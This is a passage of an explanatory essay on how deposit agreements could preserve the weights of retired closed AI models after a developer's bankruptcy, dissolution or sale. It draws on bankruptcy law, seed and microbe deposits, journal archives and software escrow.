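An old model may have no buyer, because free open models have often caught up with a closed one by the time it is retired, and historical interest in it would not raise money for creditors. Section 554 allows a trustee to abandon property that is a burden to the estate or has "inconsequential value" to it. Abandoned property normally goes back to the bankrupt company. Alder would regain title to its weights, but after a Chapter 7 case it would probably have no money, staff or working directors. The host would still owe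 Alder the file, but probably nobody would be left to request it.

This can also happen without anyone deciding it. If Alder had listed the deposit among its assets and the trustee did nothing with it, the deposit would return to Alder when the case closed. If Alder had forgotten to list it, the deposit would stay in the estate after the case closed, and someone who found out about it later could ask the court to reopen the case. Forgetting is quite likely, since free storage leaves no bills for a trustee to find.

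Bankruptcy filings are mostly public, so an archive that monitored them could offer to buy the weights from a trustee who was about to abandon them. The trustee might well accept a few thousand dollars. The archive would then be Alder's successor in title and could collect the deposit. It would need to make sure the sale included the key.

In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in breach of state laws that protect the public from an identified hazard. A state might rely on that decision if Alder's model were unusually good at designing weapons. The state would have to identify a suitable law and explain why an encrypted file in a guarded vault posed a hazard comparable to the oil.

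### When the company dissolves

A company can also pay its debts and dissolve without going bankrupt. Delaware keeps a dissolved company in existence for three years so that it can settle its affairs. During that time Alder's managers could sell the deposit, give it away or pass it to the shareholders with any other remaining assets.

If they overlooked it, nobody would automatically have authority to speak for Alder after the three years. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver later, at the request of a creditor, a shareholder or anyone else who shows good cause. The host might persuade the court that it qualified, but a historian would have a harder time. Until somebody applied, the host would be storing something it could neither release nor throw away, as Norway would be with a box from a vanished gene bank.

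In their last weeks, some companies help customers keep their products working. In late 2024 Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, warned owners that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. It later released software that let owners run a substitute server at home. Moxie relied on another company's language model for conversation, so the release did not preserve any weights. A failing AI developer could publish its own weights, but if it had unpaid debts, its creditors could object that it was giving away something they might have sold.

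### When the key goes with the company

In any of these endings, one person could own the weights while someone else had the key, or the key could be lost. Liquidators often wipe a company's laptops before selling them, to protect confidential information, and this would erase any key stored there. If Alder kept its key with a cloud provider and stopped paying, the provider could eventually close the account and delete the key. The engineer who remembered where the paper copy was might have left months earlier.

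Under section 542 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a court can order people who hold records about a bankrupt company's property to hand them over to the trustee. If Alder had split the key among several outsiders, the trustee could ask for such an order against them, though no order could recover a key that no longer exists. A recovered key would help whoever bought the weights, including a buyer Alder would have objected to.

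In 2002 the Ivar Aasen Centre, a museum of Norwegian language and culture, could not open its catalogue of about 11,000 books because the archivist who had set the password had died. The centre appealed to the public, and within hours someone found that the password was the surname of the collection's former owner, spelled backwards. Guessing would not recover a random 256-bit key.

Norway could open a foil packet in an emergency, but Alder's host could not read the file even with a court order. The host would probably not know that the key was lost, because fixity checks don't test whether the key still exists. A trustee who did know would have no reason to look for a buyer, since the file would be worth nothing without its key.

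### The sale of 23andMe's genetic data

The 23andMe bankruptcy is a well-documented example of what a court does with an insolvent company's sensitive holdings. 23andMe tested DNA from saliva and had about 13 million customers. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of claims over a breach in which hackers reached the data of about 7 million people. *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the opinion of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, describes an auction with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit created by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki to buy the company, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not bid again.

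More than 30 states at first objected to the 23andMe sale. Five still opposed it at the hearing, arguing that their laws required each customer's consent before the company transferred genetic data. 23andMe replied that bankruptcy law overrode those state laws because its privacy policy allowed a sale. The judge disagreed, saying that a bankrupt seller generally has to obey the same transfer laws as anyone else, including those on firearms and human organs. By the same reasoning, if a legislature restricted who could receive the weights of a dangerous model, a trustee selling them would have to comply.

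He approved the sale anyway because of how 23andMe had structured it. The company would move its data into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. As he read them, the state laws did not require consent for a transfer within the same corporate family and did not regulate who owned the subsidiary. A deposit contract could have the same weakness. If it forbade Alder to pass its weights to a competitor but did not mention changes of ownership, the competitor could get the weights by buying Alder.

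Neil Richards, a law professor who served as the case's privacy ombudsman, wanted TTAM to promise never to use the data against its customers' best interests. The judge called the idea creative but would not impose it. He asked who would decide what such a duty required and who could enforce it, and suggested that legislatures take it up. TTAM did agree to some protections, including limits on future sales and a ban on sharing personal information with insurers. California asked an appeals court to stop the sale while it challenged the decision, but the court refused in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss, which represented 23andMe.

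Someone who asked a court to make a buyer preserve a model's weights would face the judge's questions about enforcement, and would start from a weaker position than people trying to protect their personal information. The Bankruptcy Code provides for an ombudsman when a company sells personal information in breach of its privacy policy, but not for anyone to represent historians or the model.

The comparison has an important limit because the company that failed, 23andMe, was the custodian. It held material from its customers, who could still tell it to delete their data, and about 1.9 million closed their accounts after the bankruptcy began. With Alder, the owner fails and the custodian is sound, so the 23andMe case is a better guide to what would happen if a host of weights went bankrupt. In that situation, the case is fairly reassuring about title. The judge found that 23andMe was selling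 only its own interests, so a Texan who owned her saliva sample before the sale would still own it afterwards. By the same logic, a bankrupt host's creditors could not sell Alder's weights, because the deposit gave the host no title to them. The host might still run out of money to keep the disks working.

### An AI company in bankruptcy

The AI company Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, listing assets and debts of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Daily Sabah's *AI startup Character.ai files for bankruptcy protection* (2026). It planned to wind down its platform if it could not find a buyer willing to run it.

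Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026) describes the licence as perpetual and non-exclusive, so Character.AI would keep ownership and could sell the same technology to someone else. Disney also agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of the remaining staff, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). If Character.AI had a sealed deposit of its weights, the people who knew where the key was might be working for Disney by the time a buyer wanted the weights.

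Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the lead bidder for the platform, offered to pay $10 million and take on some of the company's obligations. Its founders set it up on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its bid. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected because they were worried about private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them children's. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The business magazine Inc. Russia wrote on 2 December that the court was due to consider the sale on 3 and 4 December.

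Reports of Character.AI's sale focus on users' chats and hardly mention the models. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* quotes the company's plan to sell "all or substantially all of our assets", which would ordinarily include any weights it owned. A buyer whose backer the public can't identify might therefore get the models as part of a $10 million purchase. The states asked the court to protect the users and had no particular reason to ask what would happen to the models. Some of the weights may survive elsewhere whatever the buyer does, because Google's 2024 licence covered the company's language models and Google may have taken a copy.

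Privacy can also be a reason to destroy weights, because a model trained on people's chats may have memorised parts of them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. If a regulator made the same demand of a bankrupt chatbot company, the company would have to destroy any deposited copy as well.

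Buyers do sometimes accept limits to get a sale approved. Inc. Russia also reports that in November 2026 Google paid $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages from Spirit Airlines, another bankrupt company, which it planned to use to develop products and train AI. The court allowed the sale after Google agreed to leave out personal information about passengers and sensitive material about employees, who were people able to complain. Documented cases of closed weights lost when a company shut down are hard to find, partly because a failing company has little reason to announce what it has deleted.

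### When the host changes hands

A host can also change owners while it holds a deposit. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue and concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for a position at the centre of open AI. In its announcement, Nvidia said that the site hosts more than 3 million models and would remain an open platform. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips, according to Gizmodo.

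Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

Developers who put their models on Hugging Face did not choose Nvidia as their host, and some of them compete with it. Most can easily move, because their models are public and anyone can republish them elsewhere. A black-box depositor that disliked its host's new owner could withdraw its file, but only if the depositor still existed. If Alder had already dissolved, the new owner would take custody of its sealed weights with no depositor left to object.

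Encryption would keep the new owner from reading the file, but the new owner could still close the service. Under a contract like Norway's, that would take only a change of policy and a year's notice, and nobody would be at Alder's office to receive the notice. One good reason to prefer the Norwegian state as a host is that it can't be sold to a new owner.

### A promise for the life of the company

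Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. An outside deposit would matter most if the company failed, because the promise would then end.

The promise might not last even that long in practice. If another company bought Anthropic's shares, the promise would still apply to Anthropic as a subsidiary, but the new managers could withdraw it, and it is unclear who could sue to stop them. If a bankruptcy court approved a sale of the assets, the buyer would get the weights, but the promise would still bind only the old company. The buyer would be bound only by what it had agreed to in the sale.

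A deposit on Svalbard's terms would preserve the weights during the months when their ownership was uncertain and cloud companies were closing unpaid accounts. That could give an archive enough time to hear about the bankruptcy and make an offer. The deposit would not change who ended up owning the weights, so to protect them from an indifferent buyer, Anthropic would have to give someone else rights in them and a way to get the key while it was still solvent.

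## What terms would a deposit agreement for weights need?

A deposit agreement for weights would have to say what happens if the developer disappears, which Norway's seed contract mostly leaves out. It would need to name someone who may receive the file, set the conditions for handing it over, and make sure that person can get the key. Lawyers have already written similar terms for other deposits. Inventors deposit microbes that they promise not to take back, publishers deposit journals that an archive may open if the publisher closes, and software companies deposit source code for their customers.

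### Microbes deposited for a patent

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for others to repeat it. No description would let a reader make another copy of a bacterium found in soil, so patent offices ask for a sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit with a recognised collection counts in every member country.

The treaty's regulations, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, restrict the owner much more than Norway's contract does. The depositor promises in writing not to withdraw the microbe. The collection must keep it for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the last request for a sample. If the collection charges for storage, it must set one fee for the whole period, so the microbe stays in storage even if the depositor later goes bankrupt.

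The collection also has to open what it stores to test whether the microbe is alive, both on arrival and at reasonable intervals afterward. The depositor must declare any known dangers to health or the environment, and the collection passes the warning on with every sample.

A patent office can get a sample if it needs one for a patent case, and so can anyone the depositor authorises. Anyone else needs a certificate from a patent office confirming their legal right to a sample. The collection's staff are experts in microbes, not patents, and this arrangement means they don't have to judge who is entitled to one. An organisation holding AI weights would benefit from the same division of work.

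If a collection stops doing its job, the country that vouched for it must ensure, "to the fullest extent possible", that its samples and files move promptly to another recognised collection. Norway has not made a similar commitment for seeds.

### Journals that open when the publisher closes

A library that bought a journal on paper kept its volumes if the publisher failed. When journals moved online, libraries paid for access to a website and could lose the journal entirely if the publisher failed. Two non-profit archives, CLOCKSS and Portico, now store copies that nobody may read until the publisher stops providing them.

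CLOCKSS spreads its copies over 12 academic institutions. Its *Participating Publisher Agreement* (2024) bars the publisher and any later owner from withdrawing a journal unless CLOCKSS closes or seriously breaks its obligations. CLOCKSS will still make the publisher a copy of its files for a fee and keep the original, which Norway can't do with deposited seeds.

CLOCKSS makes a journal free for anyone to read if the rights holder agrees, or if no publisher has offered it for six months in a row. In the second case, the board must first try to contact the publisher at least twice, and it may consult an independent expert. At least three-quarters of the board must then vote in favour, and no more than two members may object. According to CLOCKSS (2022), the board represents 12 libraries and 12 publishers, so if each has one vote, at least six publishers must support opening another publisher's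 work.

Portico is more cautious. Under its *Publication License Agreement (E-Journals)* (2015), Portico gives the publisher 30 days' written notice and then opens the journal only to participating libraries. It closes the journal again if the publisher or a successor puts it back online.

CLOCKSS has had to apply its rules over a publisher's objection. The Japan Institute of Heterocyclic Chemistry joined in 2011 with its journal *Heterocycles*, on terms that would make the articles free to everyone after a closure. In December 2023 the journal suspended publication, and its old articles disappeared from the web. Chemistry World reported that a Cambridge chemist discovered this when he looked for a paper. On 25 June 2024 CLOCKSS made the journal's entire output since 1973, about 18,000 articles, freely available.

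The institute took legal action. Dave Hansen, who runs the Authors Alliance, guessed that the institute might be negotiating to move the journal to a new publisher, which would not want free copies in circulation. Neither side answered Chemistry World's questions, and reports of the outcome are hard to find. Even with a clear six-month rule, a silent owner may still exist and object to the release. CLOCKSS has a procedure for taking an opened journal offline again, but that would achieve little for weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

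A deposit can also be incomplete, as the closure of EMH Swiss Medical Publishers in 2024 showed. CLOCKSS opened six of EMH's journals after they had been offline for six months, but not a seventh, *Swiss Medical Weekly*, because a supporting association still publishes it. EMH had deposited only part of what it had published in the six, so CLOCKSS had to ask libraries for printed copies to scan. An incomplete deposit could be a bigger problem for a model than for a journal, because the model may not work at all without its tokenizer.

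### Source code held for a customer

A business that licenses software usually gets the working program but not its source code, the text that programmers need to repair it. If the vendor fails, the business may depend on a program that nobody can fix. In software escrow, the vendor leaves the source code with an agent, who releases it to the business under agreed conditions.

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) is a typical contract. To get the code, the customer sends the agent a sworn notice that, for example, the vendor has closed or stopped supporting the product. The agent forwards the notice, and if the vendor doesn't object within ten business days, the agent releases the code within the next ten. If the vendor objects, an arbitrator decides from the documents alone. The customer must keep the code secret and may use it only to continue the service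 it was already entitled to.

The template also allows a release if the vendor sells the software and the buyer doesn't offer the customer similar protection within 60 days. Svalbard's contract puts no such condition on a successor.

Bankruptcy is the most obvious reason for releasing the code but the least reliable, because American courts often disregard clauses that take effect only because a company has become insolvent. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1988, separately lets customers keep their rights in the intellectual property if a bankrupt vendor's trustee rejects the licence. GC AI's *Software Escrow Clause* explains that lawyers write escrow agreements as supplements to the licence so that the agreements get the same protection. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) advises that the customer's right to use the code should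 typically last as long as the original licence.

The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so this protection should extend to weights even if copyright doesn't cover them. Portico's contract with publishers invokes the same section. But the section protects only someone who already has a licence when the bankruptcy begins, so a museum that a developer had only mentioned as a possible future recipient might have no rights to keep.

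Escrow deposits may also be incomplete or out of date, a well-known practical weakness. Escrow London's template requires the vendor to deposit each new release, along with the passwords, a list of the tools needed to build the program and the names of the staff who understand it. But a vendor gains little from doing this carefully. The agent tests the deposit only if somebody orders a test, and even then doesn't guarantee that it is complete. A customer could therefore pay the fees for years and then receive code that doesn't work. Agents also typically resist any liability for the release, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*.

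### Terms for weights

Nobody seems to have published a contract for depositing closed weights, so the terms proposed here borrow from all these arrangements. They can be tested on Alder, the imaginary Delaware company that deposited a retired model with a Norwegian host.

Alder would name an archive as its successor for the deposit, and a second in case the first had closed, so that the host would not have to investigate who had inherited what. Alder should grant the archive a licence immediately, even if the archive may not use it until later, so that Section 365(n) can protect the licence. Alder could replace the archive only with another non-profit of the same kind, because if it could cancel the arrangement at will, a bankruptcy trustee acting in its name could too. The cost is mostly lawyers' time, plus whatever a future buyer would deduct from the price because an archive also had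 rights in the model.

Release conditions need more care for weights than for journals. CLOCKSS may open a journal once readers have been unable to get it for six months, and every retired closed model would meet that test. For weights, release should require that nobody is looking after them any more. Alder could confirm once a year that it still exists and still wants the deposit. If it missed a confirmation, or if a buyer of the weights did not accept the deposit agreement within 60 days, the archive could apply for the file. Vague conditions can lead to long disputes. For example, an escrow contract from SourceFile (2000) allowed release after any event that showed "with reasonable certainty" that the vendor was unable or unwilling to meet its obligations, and lawyers could argue for months over whether an event met that standard.

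An independent certifier, such as an arbitrator or a retired judge, should decide whether a condition has occurred, rather than the host or the archive, which wants the file. The certifier could write to Alder's last managers and any trustee, publish a notice and wait a year. That is twice as long as CLOCKSS waits, but nobody urgently needs a retired model, and a mistaken release might be impossible to undo. A certificate might cost several thousand dollars, which the archive could pay from money Alder had set aside.

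A limit on withdrawal would protect the deposit from Alder's future managers. They could get a copy whenever they asked, as a publisher can at CLOCKSS, but the host would keep its own copy for 30 years, the minimum storage period for a microbe deposited for a patent. The managers couldn't have that copy destroyed early unless a court ordered it or the model turned out to be dangerous. This is the most burdensome term for Alder, because the company may one day badly want the freedom to delete the model. Lawyers suing Alder could also demand access to a model that it would otherwise have deleted.

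The key has to survive Alder as well. Alder could keep the whole key and also split it among five outsiders, any three of whom could rebuild it. None of them should work for a host, so that a thief would have to corrupt three of them and also get the file from somewhere else. Paying and occasionally replacing the holders would cost a few thousand dollars a year at most. The bigger drawback is that Alder has to trust them. If they can open the file after Alder is gone, they could also open it while Alder still exists, and only their contracts and the host's refusal to hand over the file would stop them.

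Somebody also has to check that the deposit works. An independent engineer could do this at Alder's premises by restoring the model from the package alone, before Alder encrypted it. Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each and together rent for about $50 an hour. A day's test would cost a little over $1,000 in computing time, plus the engineer's fee. If the tokenizer were missing, the engineer would find out while Alder's staff could still supply it. Repeating the test every ten years would show whether the software still ran, but it would be harder because somebody would have to decrypt the weights first.

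Alder should pay for everything at the start. CLOCKSS charges publishers between $265 and $31,455 a year, depending on their revenue, plus a small fee for each article. If one publisher stops paying, CLOCKSS can keep its journals because hundreds of others still contribute. A host with five AI companies as customers would have no such cushion. Suppose that storage, checks, key holders and office work cost $5,000 a year and a test every ten years costs $20,000, so that the average is $7,000 a year. If investments earn 3% above inflation, the deposit needs:

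7,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $233,000 to pay for storage indefinitely, or

7,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $137,000 to pay for 30 years.

Even the larger sum is less than 0.25% of the cost of training a $100 million model. The money should be in a separate trust that neither Alder's creditors nor the host's can reach.

A second host would protect the weights if the first one closed, lost the file or fell out with its government. CLOCKSS advises publishers that copies are safer when the organisations storing them use different software, have different managers and are far apart. Portico has arranged for the Dutch national library to hold a replica of its archive, according to the Center for Research Libraries. If Portico itself closed, it would look for another non-profit to take over or, failing that, give copies to the publisher and to an institution such as the Library of Congress (Portico 2016). A host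 of encrypted weights could commit to the same plan, since it could pass on the file without revealing the weights. Storing a second copy costs very little, but Alder would have to negotiate a second contract.

The contract must also limit what the archive may do with a model it receives. Portico gives participating libraries access to most of the journals it has opened, but only libraries that had already bought a digital collection can read that collection, according to Portico's *Triggered content*. Access to a model could widen in a similar way. For the first ten years after release, the archive might let approved researchers send prompts to the model on its own guarded machines. It could publish the weights later if outside testers found that open models had overtaken the old one in every dangerous skill they tested. The contract would forbid the archive to sell access at any stage.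 These limits would protect what remains of the trade secret, but the archive would have to pay for chips and security guards, and a poor archive might prefer to leave the file sealed.

### When a liquidator wants to sell the weights

Suppose Alder goes bankrupt and its trustee asks the host for the weights to sell. Under Svalbard's terms, the host would hand over the deposit and keep no copy. Under the proposed terms, it would send the trustee a copy and keep its own. The trustee could sell Alder's title and the buyer could use the model, but neither could destroy the copy in Norway.

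The trustee might reject the deposit agreement in order to sell the model without it. The archive could then rely on Section 365(n). The Supreme Court also held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) that a bankrupt company which rejects a licence breaks the contract but doesn't cancel the rights it has already granted. A sale "free and clear" of other people's claims is a greater threat. In a 2014 case about the cupcake chain Crumbs, a New Jersey bankruptcy court decided that such a sale did not end licensees' rights unless they had agreed to it. Another court might disagree, so the archive would need notice of the sale in time to object.

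A deposit agreement is most vulnerable to claims by the depositor's lenders. CLOCKSS's licence from each publisher is expressly subject to the rights of the publisher's creditors. If a bank took Alder's weights as security before the deposit, the bank's claim would probably come first. Alder should therefore get the bank's written consent when it signs the agreement. Creditors could also challenge a licence that Alder granted for free while insolvent.

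The creditors could fairly complain that the deposit lowers the price of the weights, because a secret is worth less if somebody else has a copy. The archive's duty of secrecy would prevent most of that loss, and a retired model that free models have surpassed may have little value to lose anyway.

### When the developer wants the model deleted

Now suppose Alder is in good health and discovers that its old model can design biological weapons. CLOCKSS and the Budapest Treaty both forbid withdrawal, and neither has an exception that would let Alder destroy the deposit. A contract for weights needs one, which could work as follows:

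1. Alder notifies the hosts, the archive and an independent evaluator. From that moment nobody may release the model.
2. The evaluator has 60 days to study Alder's evidence or test the model at Alder's premises.
3. If the evaluator agrees that the model is dangerous, Alder destroys its key and the outsiders destroy their pieces. The hosts delete their copies.

Only three of the five outsiders would have to comply, since the other two couldn't rebuild the key. The 60 days seem tolerable because the file would stay encrypted, and a thief would need three pieces of the key as well as a copy of the file. The review would stop a company from getting rid of an embarrassing model by claiming it was dangerous.

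A suitable evaluator is harder to find. Government testing centres such as AISI and CAISI have the skills, but nobody has given them this job. A government might also prefer to keep a model that is very good at breaking into foreign computers.

Alternatively, Alder could have the right to delete the model on its own if one of its directors publicly swore that the model was dangerous. That would be faster, and it would probably satisfy Haggstrom, who wants developers to be free to destroy such models. A dishonest director or a later buyer of the company could abuse this right. It still seems the better version for a model well ahead of every open one, because wrongly keeping the weights could do far more harm than wrongly deleting them. The review is worth the delay for an ordinary chatbot from 2024.

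### When the host's country changes its policy

A new Norwegian government might decide it no longer wanted foreign AI models in the country. If Alder still existed, it could move the file during the notice period. If Alder no longer existed, the contract would have to specify where the host should send the file and require it to send the prepaid money there too. Under the Budapest Treaty, a country must arrange such a move when a collection fails. A contract with a private host would not bind Norway to do this, but Alder might get that promise if the Norwegian state were the host, as it is for seeds.

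An export ban would be worse, because the host might be unable to send the file anywhere. The journal archives' contracts excuse either side if government restrictions prevent it from performing, and Portico's includes "the denial or cancellation of any export or other necessary license". A host of weights would want the same clause, since it could hardly agree to break the law. Alder would therefore have to rely on the copy in another country, which should have its own export policy. Norway follows the European Union's list of controlled goods, so a second host in Sweden might face the same ban at about the same time. A host in Canada would be a better choice.

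Export controls in the depositor's own country could block the deposit. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. A later government could introduce a similar rule, particularly for models with strong cyber skills.

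Encryption may help with export controls. American export regulations generally don't treat sending technology or software abroad as an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and isn't stored in certain countries, such as Russia or China. But giving a foreigner the key can require a licence, and the exception applies only if the sender hasn't given any third party the means of decryption. A cautious lawyer might worry that five key holders count as third parties even though none has a complete key. Alder could ask the government for a ruling or a licence.

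Naming an American archive as the successor would also help. The copy in Norway would then be only a spare, and a host in the United States could release the model to the archive without exporting it. The second host would be the natural choice to hold the American copy, if Alder was willing to have one host in the United States.

### Would it still be a black box?

Strictly speaking, a contract with release conditions is not a black-box deposit. As long as Alder confirms its deposit each year, the host may not open the file or give it to anyone without Alder's permission, as with seeds. Once Alder is gone and the certifier has agreed, the deposit works like software escrow, except that an archive receives the file instead of a customer. Even Svalbard's contract doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because it allows for successors.

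The label matters less than who would have rights in the file if Alder failed. In escrow, the weights usually still belong to Alder, and the archive's position depends on its licence. Alder could instead transfer the deposited copy and the rights in it to an irrevocable trust, whose trustee would have to manage them for the benefit of future researchers. If Alder completed this gift while solvent, its creditors would find it hard to undo, but Alder couldn't undo it either. A company that won't accept a 30-year limit on deletion is unlikely to accept a trust.

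### Would developers sign it?

Governments would not have sent seeds to a vault that took rights in them, and AI companies could react the same way to these terms. Journals are a more encouraging precedent, because publishers joined CLOCKSS even though they can't take their journals back. The Society for Scholarly Publishing's notice *How Does an Archive Guarantee “Forever”?* (2018) gave CLOCKSS 260 participants, apparently publishers, and CLOCKSS (2022) reported 491 participating publishers. They may have noticed that CLOCKSS rarely opens anything. When it published its primer, it had released 66 of more than 35,000 journals.

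But publishers were giving up less than an AI company would. Thousands of subscribers can already read a journal, so depositing a sealed copy doesn't put a secret at risk. The other depositors get something valuable in return. An inventor who deposits a microbe may get a patent, which usually lasts 20 years, and a software vendor who agrees to escrow may win a customer. Hardly anybody pays for a retired model, so its developer would mainly gain credibility from depositing it.

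Some customers might give developers a stronger incentive to deposit weights. A hospital that used a model to help with diagnoses might want to be able to rerun it years later if a patient sued. Before signing a contract, it could ask the developer to deposit the weights, much as software customers ask for escrow. A government that buys a lot of AI services could do the same without passing a law.

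A developer could also start with the terms that cost it least while it is in business:

| Term | While Alder is in business | If somebody buys the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Named archive | Alder chooses it and may switch to another | The buyer may switch but not cancel |
| Release conditions | No effect if Alder confirms each year | The buyer can confirm instead |
| Running test, prepaid funding, second host | Alder pays and makes the arrangements | The protection continues |
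| Outside key holders | Alder must trust them not to conspire | The key survives even if Alder's copy doesn't |
| Limits on the archive's use | No effect on Alder | Most of the secret's value survives |
| Limits on deletion | Alder can't have the host's copy destroyed at will | The buyer can't either |

Only the limits on deletion clearly take away control that Alder would have at Svalbard. If Alder removed them, it would need a matching right to order the key holders to destroy their pieces. Without them, the agreement would still protect the weights if Alder dissolved and forgot about them, or if a trustee abandoned them because nobody wanted to buy. It would not protect the weights from a buyer that wanted to destroy the model, because any power Alder keeps passes to whoever takes over the company.
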